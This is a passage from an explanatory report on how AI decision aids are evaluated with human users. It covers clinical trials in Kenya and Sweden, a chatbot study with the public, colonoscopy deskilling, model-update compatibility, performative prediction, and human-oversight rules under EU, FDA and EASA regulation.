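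Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 patient visits to 106 clinicians, comparing visits with and without the AI Consult tool. Independent physicians who reviewed records of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool, or one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. But the difference in how patients later felt could be due to chance, with 3.8 per cent of the AI group saying they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. When language models reviewed the records instead of physicians, the apparent reduction in treatment errors rose to 22 per cent, so using AI to grade AI-assisted work to save money may overstate the benefit. The authors included staff of both Penda and OpenAI.

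Researchers at the Kenya Medical Research Institute's programme with Wellcome then led a randomized trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged. The table gives odds ratios adjusted for clinician and clinic. Figures below 1 favour the tool in the first two rows, and figures above 1 favour it in the others.

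| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis recorded | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan recorded | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |

The tool improved what clinicians wrote down, but the trial did not show that patients did better. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with the tool, whereas the adjusted ratio indicates fewer failures with it. This is probably because the two groups of clinicians were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If failures are more common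 at some clinics, comparing the totals is misleading. The adjustment is sensible, but a result whose direction depends on it is weak evidence of benefit.

The ratings of recorded decisions also need cautious interpretation. Reviewers preferred the treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in specific practices such as using antibiotics correctly, prescribing malaria drugs or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved small groups, so they may have missed real differences. Because the tool checks records, it may also have improved what clinicians wrote down more than how they treated patients.

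Clinicians left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28 per cent of cases. A test of the model alone would have measured the quality of the alerts but not how clinicians responded to them.

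### Why patient outcomes were so hard to measure

Few patients in primary care become seriously ill within two weeks, so a trial needs a great many of them to detect an improvement. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number is:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of patients with a bad outcome in the two groups. If the tool cut treatment failures from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent, close to the trial's estimate of its effect, researchers would need about 21,600 patients in total. If it cut deaths and hospital admissions from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent, they would need about 109,000. Both figures are too low in practice, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than unrelated patients.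 Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

MASAI also had a rare outcome, but it could recruit over 100,000 women because each participant required less work. The Swedish researchers could randomize images automatically and look up cancers in a registry. In Kenya, research assistants had to screen patients and obtain written consent, researchers had to check on them two weeks later, and experts had to decide whether treatment had failed.

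Researchers also have to choose which outcome to count. Breast screening looks for one disease, but a primary-care adviser might prevent a missed case of malaria, an unnecessary antibiotic or a late referral, and no single-disease measure covers them all. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinician who says that without AI Consult she would have missed a referral for a child who may need surgery. A delay in that child's diagnosis could have mattered a great deal without causing a treatment failure within 14 days. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open question which main outcome to use for such a general-purpose tool.

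Accounts of the same trial can also emphasize different outcomes. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the study, leads with the reviewers' ratings. The paper's summary stresses that the tool did not reduce treatment failure. Both are accurate, but a health ministry deciding whether to buy the tool should give more weight to the treatment failure result, because better decisions matter mainly for their expected benefit to patients.

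### When members of the public ask a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports an Oxford-led randomized study of chatbots with people who had no clinician to help them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and severe headache. Participants had to say which conditions might be the cause and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

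The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models. The table compares those answers with what the models mentioned in conversation with participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

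Participants using the chatbots did far worse than the models alone. At most 34.5 per cent of final answers in any of the three chatbot groups included a relevant condition, and at most 44.2 per cent gave the right action. The control group was just as good at choosing an action and better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. At that ratio, if a third of chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47 per cent of the control group did.

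Averaged across the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell from about 95 per cent when the model was given the whole scenario to about 69 per cent in conversation, and then to about a third in the participants' answers. The first drop happened partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second drop happened because participants did not pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34 per cent of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the model's suggestions at random.

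The study has limits. Participants imagined symptoms they had read about, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or worry more. Three doctors agreed on the right action for each case, but the choice between a routine appointment and urgent care can be a matter of judgment, and even the models alone matched the doctors only 56 per cent of the time on average. The models were also old by the time the study was published. Newer ones may generate better questions, but they too depend on what people tell them.

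### What conversation adds to testing

A tester can run the same mammogram file through any number of products, but a chatbot's input is written by its user. If a case involves eight relevant facts and a patient may mention or omit each one, the first message could contain any of 2⁸, or 256, selections of facts, even before differences in wording. The model's reply then affects what the patient types next. Some participants in Bean and colleagues' study asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the answers they were likely to get.

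Models can also give different answers to nearly identical questions. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A tester who tried only the first message would have passed the model. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100 conversations about a medical scenario, a tester needs about 300 independent conversations about that scenario to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the advice at least once. Developers can reduce this variation by limiting how randomly the model chooses its words, as Penda did, but a small change in the user's wording can still alter the answer.

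Tests without human participants predicted these problems poorly. Bean and colleagues found little correlation between the results and the models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics. When they replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients got better results than the human participants, showed less humanlike variation, and gave only a weak indication of which cases would go wrong. This is direct evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' warning against substituting simulated partners for people. Model rankings can also change in conversation. Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming conditions alone but mentioned a relevant one most often in conversation, although that lead was small enough to be chance.

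A conversational adviser can also argue for its answer, giving reasons for as long as the user keeps objecting, whereas mammogram software can't respond to a radiologist who doubts one of its marks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems changed people's minds more than expert humans did. The experts included world-championship debaters who had prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

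The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. A busy doctor might be able to check one argument for a diagnosis but not ten, so designers could help by limiting how much an adviser writes.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test clinical advice, and persuasiveness is useful when the advice is right. In the medical studies, people more often relied on the advice too little than too much. Chatbot users overlooked relevant conditions that the model had mentioned, and Kenyan clinicians did not fully act on most red alerts. A more persuasive adviser might have helped both groups, but it could be just as convincing when it was wrong. An evaluator can measure that risk only by including enough cases with wrong advice. Deliberately giving wrong advice about real patients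 would be unethical, so these tests have to use written cases or actors.

### How far the contrast holds

Image readers also depend on the people who use them. In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of the 655 women whose scans were flagged as extra-high-risk. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 recalls, most of them probably false alarms, to the 1,110 that took place. Hernström and colleagues therefore credit the radiologists' final say with keeping false positives low.

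The way radiologists receive the software's output may matter as much as its accuracy. MASAI's designers deliberately showed radiologists the risk scores, hoping to make them more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. They call this a "beneficial bias", the same kind of influence that made volunteers in the face-matching experiments quicker to accept a match. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD study the software acted as an independent third reader and radiologists did not see its results. In two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, adding AI to existing reading raised cancer detection by only 4 to 5 per cent. The increase in MASAI was 29 per cent, and different software might explain part of the gap.

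The radiologists may also have improved with practice. Among the first 80,000 or so women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity and trust helped widen the gap by the end of the trial. Judging from the published rates, detection among the remaining women rose to roughly 7.2 per 1,000 with AI support and fell to about 4.6 without it. Practice with the software cannot explain the fall, so chance probably accounts for some of the change.

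MASAI therefore tested one particular combination of software, radiologists and reading rules. It had no group in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show that the radiologists improved on the software. The Kenyan trial had no software-only group either.

Advisers can be useful when their role is narrow. The Kenyan clinics and one group in the Oxford-led study both used versions of GPT-4o. In the clinics, trained staff filled in a structured record, the software determined when to consult the model, and the reply was a colour with a short reason and a suggested action. Reviewers rated the resulting decisions more highly. In the Oxford-led study, members of the public had to decide for themselves what to type and which parts of the reply mattered, and the model did not improve their decisions. This is not a controlled comparison, because the users, tasks and measures all differed,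 but it suggests that much of the difficulty comes from open-ended conversation and that designers can remove some of that difficulty.

Giving an adviser a fixed place in the workflow makes it more like an image reader, but researchers still need an outcome they can later confirm. Penda could test AI Consult on one condition at a time, such as high blood pressure, where later readings would show whether treatment had worked. That would make a trial easier to interpret, but it would leave out most of the visits in which the tool might help.

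## How people, models and cases change after release

A trial measures how well a person and an AI work together during one period. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, detection with AI support rose over time, possibly because radiologists were getting used to the software. A hospital that later buys the same software may get a different result even if the code hasn't changed. Its doctors may learn to use the software better or lose practice at working without it, and their decisions may change which cases and records come next. If the developer updates the software, its errors may move to cases that doctors no longer check.

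### Learning when to rely on the system

People usually start using a system without knowing where it fails. In the fracture example, the AI alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, and a doctor who chooses less well between its answers and her own gets 77. If she learns which fractures the AI tends to miss, she may choose fairly well and get 81. A trial in her first month would then favour letting the AI decide alone, even though keeping her involved would give better results a year later.

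Experience can also make her contribute less. After a long run of good advice, she may follow the AI in 95 per cent of disagreements, whether or not it is right. If she does, she will get 79.5 cases right on average, slightly fewer than the AI gets alone.

First impressions depend partly on luck. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, about 36 per cent of users will see no errors in their first 20 cases, and about 26 per cent will see at least two. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which re-analyses an experiment by Biswas and others on how people revise their expectations of an AI, notes that such impressions can spread to other tasks. Someone who sees an AI do well may expect more of it even on a very different task. People can correct these expectations only if they find out when the AI was wrong, and in medicine that may take months.

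### Losing practice

Colonoscopy is the main test case for whether using AI makes doctors worse at working without it. A doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

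*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

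| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI was introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

However, this was an observational comparison of two periods, and the software wasn't the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.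 The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

The figures with AI on are consistent with at least two explanations. The doctors may have lost skill and the software made up about half of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas and the software helped as it normally does. Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating in their reply to a letter to the journal from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

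If the loss is real, it also distorts trials of AI. In the later period, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher in colonoscopies with AI than in those without it, which suggests that the software helped. But detection with AI was still 3.1 percentage points lower than before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the doctors in the comparison group have already been using it.

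In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reported a trial that followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, and they found no lasting loss of skill.

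| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the software was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial can't rule out a modest loss. Individual results are even less informative, because with 100 colonoscopies in each phase, a doctor's rate could easily change by 13 points through chance.

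Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss might have been temporary and might have disappeared once the software was gone. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) weakens this explanation. It reports on a centre that installed AI in only half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients seen from 2021 to 2023, detection without AI did not decline, though three years of extra practice could have hidden a loss. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak, but a temporary loss remains possible.

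Losing some unaided skill would matter even if a hospital's doctors always had the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at US veterans' facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at facilities without it. But the software was not associated with finding more sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, so doctors still have to spot those themselves.

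Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills, for instance by watching less closely for each polyp and taking more care to examine the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. The detection rate alone can't show whether doctors have made this shift.

### When an update moves the errors

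An update that makes a model more accurate can still make its user's decisions worse. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) borrow a term from software engineering, where an update is *backward compatible* if older programs still work with it. They call a model update compatible if the user can still safely trust the model in the cases where they trusted it before.

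The researchers tested this with an online game in which players decided whether objects were defective. An AI's advice was right 80 per cent of the time. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for doing so. Always accepting the advice would break even on average, so players could make money only by learning when the AI was wrong.

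Suppose 20 of 100 objects are blue squares, and the AI is wrong about all of them and right about everything else. A player who has learned this accepts the AI's advice on the other 80. The developer then raises the AI's accuracy to 85 per cent, and the player keeps accepting its advice on the same 80 objects.

| | Before the update | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 80% | 85% | 85% |
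| Errors on blue squares | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Errors on other objects | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Player's earnings | $3.20 | $3.20 | $1.20 |

The incompatible update costs the player $2.00 because the AI now makes ten errors in cases the player had stopped checking. With the compatible update, the player loses nothing and can earn more by learning which blue squares are now safe.

In the experiment, the update came halfway through 150 rounds. Players who got a more accurate but incompatible AI did worse than players who got no update, because they had to relearn when to trust it. A compatible update improved performance. The task was deliberately impossible to learn, so the experiment isolates what people learn about the AI. A doctor might lose less from an incompatible update, because she can use her own knowledge to notice when the advice on a patient looks wrong.

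Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as follows:

compatibility score = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

The incompatible update in the example scores 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. The researchers trained models on data about reoffending, credit and hospital deaths, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000, and the updates scored between 0.40 and 0.76. Most real updates probably change a model less than a 25-fold increase in data does, but the results show that better predictions don't guarantee compatibility.

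Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty for new mistakes:

total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + *λ* × penalty for errors on cases the old model got right

The developer chooses *λ*, and a larger value preserves more of the old model's correct answers. In the tests, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of predictive performance, but high compatibility could lead to a larger loss.

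Telling users about an update helps less than one might expect. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and others in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse, and a finding by Pareek and others that a simple update notice can help repair trust after failures. But trusting the updated AI more would not help the player in the example, who needs to know which objects to start checking. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the problem is worst for users who already know a system well and are confident in it. They eventually adjust, but in a hospital they may make avoidable errors before then.

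### When decisions change the next cases

Some predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions *performative* in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it predicts that the customer is likely to default on a loan, and the high rate makes default more likely.

Suppose 8 per cent of a group of customers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk leads the bank to charge enough extra interest to add 0.2 points of actual risk. Then:

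actual default rate = 8% + 0.2 × predicted default rate

If a bank predicts a default rate of 8 per cent, the actual rate will be 9.6 per cent. If it retrains its model on the new records and predicts 9.6 per cent, the actual rate will be 9.92 per cent. With further retraining, the prediction eventually settles at 10 per cent, where it matches the actual rate. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it helps to produce would leave it unchanged.

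A tester would find nothing wrong with the stable model's average prediction, although a fifth of the defaults happen only because the bank acted on it. The stable model also may not have the smallest errors. If the bank predicted 5 per cent, 9 per cent of customers would default. The prediction would be too low, but its average squared error would be 0.0835, compared with 0.09 for the stable model, because fewer defaults would make customers' outcomes easier to predict.

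Retraining doesn't always settle on a sensible prediction. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of actual risk, the bank would keep raising its prediction until it expected everyone to default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles when small changes in the model have sufficiently small effects on the data and the penalty for errors meets certain mathematical conditions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers an explanation for why retraining should settle when a model's influence is strong, assuming that the outcome has at least a small part that the model can't affect, like the 8 per cent in the bank example.

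The child-welfare tool in Allegheny County is a documented case of predictions changing decisions. The tool predicted whether a child would be removed from home, and after its introduction, screeners investigated a larger share of the highest-risk cases. An investigation could make the prediction come true by leading to a removal, or it could lead to help that keeps the child at home. It is unclear which effect was larger, but the county will have more findings about high-scoring families than it otherwise would, and a developer who retrains the tool will train it on those records.

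### Retesting a face matcher and retesting a pair

Face matchers also go out of date. An airport may install new cameras or update the software, and a police gallery may grow. But a tester can run the new version on stored photographs and compare its errors with the old version's, pair by pair. If the stored photographs no longer resemble those from the new cameras, the tester can collect new ones of known people, and neither step requires anyone to judge the faces.

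To retest a person and an AI together, researchers need new human judgments. They can't simply bring back the participants from the first trial, who have learned how the old model behaves. New participants avoid that problem, but they may use the AI differently from staff who have worked with it for a year, so a full evaluation would include both new and experienced users.

A hospital may also struggle to finish an evaluation before the next update. In the earlier example, detecting a gain of two percentage points took about 5,350 cases. A department that sees 50 suitable patients a day would need 107 days to reach that number. If the vendor updates the model every three months, the result will apply to a version that the hospital no longer uses.

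### What monitoring can record

A hospital can't repeat a full trial after every change, but it can look for signs that the old result no longer holds. The easiest sign to record is how often doctors override the AI. The record should include the software version, so the hospital can see whether behaviour changed after an update.

A change in the number of overrides is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether decisions have improved. In the fracture example, the doctor who chooses fairly well overrides the AI in 11 of 100 cases and is right in 6 of them. Suppose her overrides later fall to 6. If she has learned to drop only her 5 mistaken overrides, she gets 86 cases right. If she has stopped checking and follows the AI in 80 per cent of disagreements regardless of who is right, she gets 78 right.

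Hospitals can also measure how well doctors do without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation without it. For X-rays and mammograms, a hospital can test doctors on old images with known outcomes, so no patient has to go without the AI. A doctor can't repeat an old colonoscopy, so measuring how well doctors do real ones unaided means turning the software off for some patients.

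Such checks work better for departments than for individual doctors. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, a department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period. A doctor who did ten a week would take more than a year and a half to do enough for one period.

Finally, a hospital can record what happens to patients, such as cancers that appear after a clear result. It also needs to record who the patients are, because a change like the suspension of screening in Poland could otherwise look like a change in skill. Where predictions influence outcomes, even complete records are not enough to measure that influence. The bank's records would show 10 per cent of customers defaulting, as predicted. To measure the effect of its own decisions, the bank would have to offer the ordinary interest rate to a random sample of customers, of whom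 only 8 per cent would default.

The same approach is harder to justify when the stakes are higher. A county could hardly ignore a random sample of reports about endangered children to check how accurate its tool still is. It could more reasonably withhold the tool's score from screeners in randomly chosen cases, as the Dane County trial did with its judge.

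## Authority, responsibility and approval in high-stakes use

Monitoring a system is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on the results. If a hospital finds that an update has made its doctors' decisions worse, someone must be able to switch the software off. European law calls the organisation that puts a system into use the *deployer*, and the deployer should decide who has this authority before the first case.

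### What a deployer has to decide

A deployer has to decide who acts by default, who can override that action, how much time and information they get, and who answers for any harm.

Suppose an AI triage adviser serves a large medical team and recommends 100 treatments in an hour, 5 of them wrong. The medic in charge has time to check 20. If each treatment needs her approval, 80 casualties wait, although the advice was right for about 76 of them. If treatment goes ahead unless she vetoes it, those 76 get help sooner, but about 4 people get the wrong treatment unchecked. She formally has the final say under both rules, but the default determines what happens in the cases she has no time to check.

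A default can also make disagreement harder without forbidding it. In Allegheny County, for example, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to override the child-welfare tool's "mandatory" mark.

Responsibility for harm can take several forms. After a wrong treatment, a nurse may be disciplined, her hospital may pay compensation, and the AI vendor may lose its contract. These consequences are fairest when they fall on whoever could have prevented the mistake.

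### An arrest in Detroit

The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how blame can fall on people who had little control over the software. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), the three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

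As Green acknowledges, the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, so some of the blame was fair. But the police chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, which means that only 4 of every 100 people it picks out are the right ones. If investigators kept all 4 as suspects and cleared nine in ten of the other 96, about 10 innocent people would still be under suspicion, more than twice the number of offenders.

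A detective can check where a suspect was at the time of a theft, but he can't learn from one case how often the software fails on poor footage or on Black faces. The department and the vendors could have measured those failure rates before anyone used the system, and they chose to introduce it. Green therefore holds them more responsible than the officers.

### Human oversight in the European Union

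The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, stop the system, and "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces.

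These duties do not apply yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives two start dates, which reflect the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics and hiring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to uses under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

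Article 14 does not specify how to measure effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that a hospital's software has an override button and that staff have attended a training session. In an experiment, the inspector could insert 20 errors into old cases and count how many the staff catch. A hospital whose staff caught only 3 might still pass the checklist, although its oversight would be largely ineffective.

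The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face filmed by a street camera. A deployer may act on a match only after it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" who are competent, trained and authorised to do so. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks like those at a passport gate.

Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. It also allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, which could weaken the check because the operator may already have seen the software's result. The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A police force may therefore be exempt even though its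 mistakes can lead to an arrest.

Requiring two people to confirm a face match makes sense because both are checking the same fact. The same rule would work less well for a triage decision, where two medics can disagree without either making a mistake. If medics split 60 to 40 over whom to treat first, two chosen at random will disagree 48 per cent of the time.

### Medical software in the United States

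The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law exempts some decision support, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. According to guidance from the FDA (2026), issued on 29 January, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
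3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not "rely primarily" on them.

Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is always a device. An adviser that works from a patient's written record might meet all four and reach clinics without FDA review. The mammogram software can therefore face stricter regulation than the adviser, even though it is easier to test, because the law relies on doctors to check the adviser's recommendations.

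The FDA regulates decision-support software more strictly when doctors have little time to check it. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from information such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it is a regulated device. The FDA reasons that a professional making an urgent decision is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the software's advice, and that automation bias increases under pressure. A battlefield triage adviser would presumably be a device for the same reason.

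According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the FDA moved the time limit from the third condition to the fourth but kept its overall approach to urgent decisions. The firm adds that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the third condition, but under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. This is reasonable when doctors agree on that option, but when they disagree, a developer who shows only one option could hide the disagreement from the doctor who is supposed to review the recommendation.

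The fourth condition covers what the software is intended to allow, so a developer doesn't have to show that doctors catch its errors. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test usability. But giving clinicians the chance to review advice does not ensure that they review it well, as the Kenyan clinicians' responses to red alerts showed.

Software that advises patients directly is a device under the guidance, although the FDA refers developers to older policies, some of which waive enforcement for low-risk products.

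### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. The table follows EASA's March 2024 concept paper.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The person, with support from the AI | The person |
| 2: human–AI teaming | The person, or the AI under the person's direction | The AI can act, and the person can override it at any time |
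| 3A: supervised automation | The AI | The AI, with a person monitoring remotely |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | The AI | The AI, with no person involved |

EASA's Level 2 has two versions. In *cooperation*, the AI helps the person reach their own goal, and the designers divide the tasks in advance. In *collaboration*, the person and the AI share a goal and can redistribute the tasks as they go. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI controls the aircraft's speed while the pilot controls attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. EASA does not allow the person and the AI to have the same task at the same time.

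Dividing the work in this way makes it clear who was supposed to do what. But at Level 2 the pilot remains accountable for the whole operation, including the speed. That is fair only if she can notice a wrong speed and correct it in time. EASA says that Level 3 will require reconsidering accountability because the AI takes over the authority to decide.

EASA also restricts where AI can be used. Aircraft makers assign each component a level according to how serious its failure would be. EASA said in 2024 that it would initially exclude software trained on labelled examples from the two most critical levels, because some methods for showing it is safe did not yet exist. It restricted software trained without labels more tightly.

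In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. It also says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This condition is stricter than the FDA's because someone must verify the output, whereas the FDA requires only that a doctor have the opportunity to review the advice.

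Much of this is still guidance or a proposal. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft that extends its guidance to Level 3, and the consultation closed on 12 August.

### Do people have the abilities that the rules assume?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches:

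- Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. An official who approves every output without reading it could satisfy the letter of such a rule.
- Others leave the final decision to a person's discretion.
- The strictest require "meaningful" oversight. The person must be able to override the system, must understand it, and must consider all the relevant information. None of the documents defines when oversight is meaningful.

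Green argues that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. In several US jurisdictions, judges often detained people whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. Automation bias persisted even after training and instructions to check, and explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong advice. Green points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then expect the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own.

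Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes poor systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, in sentencing, provided they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score is useless if it never changes a sentence and has to be good enough for that purpose if it does.

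He would require an agency to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

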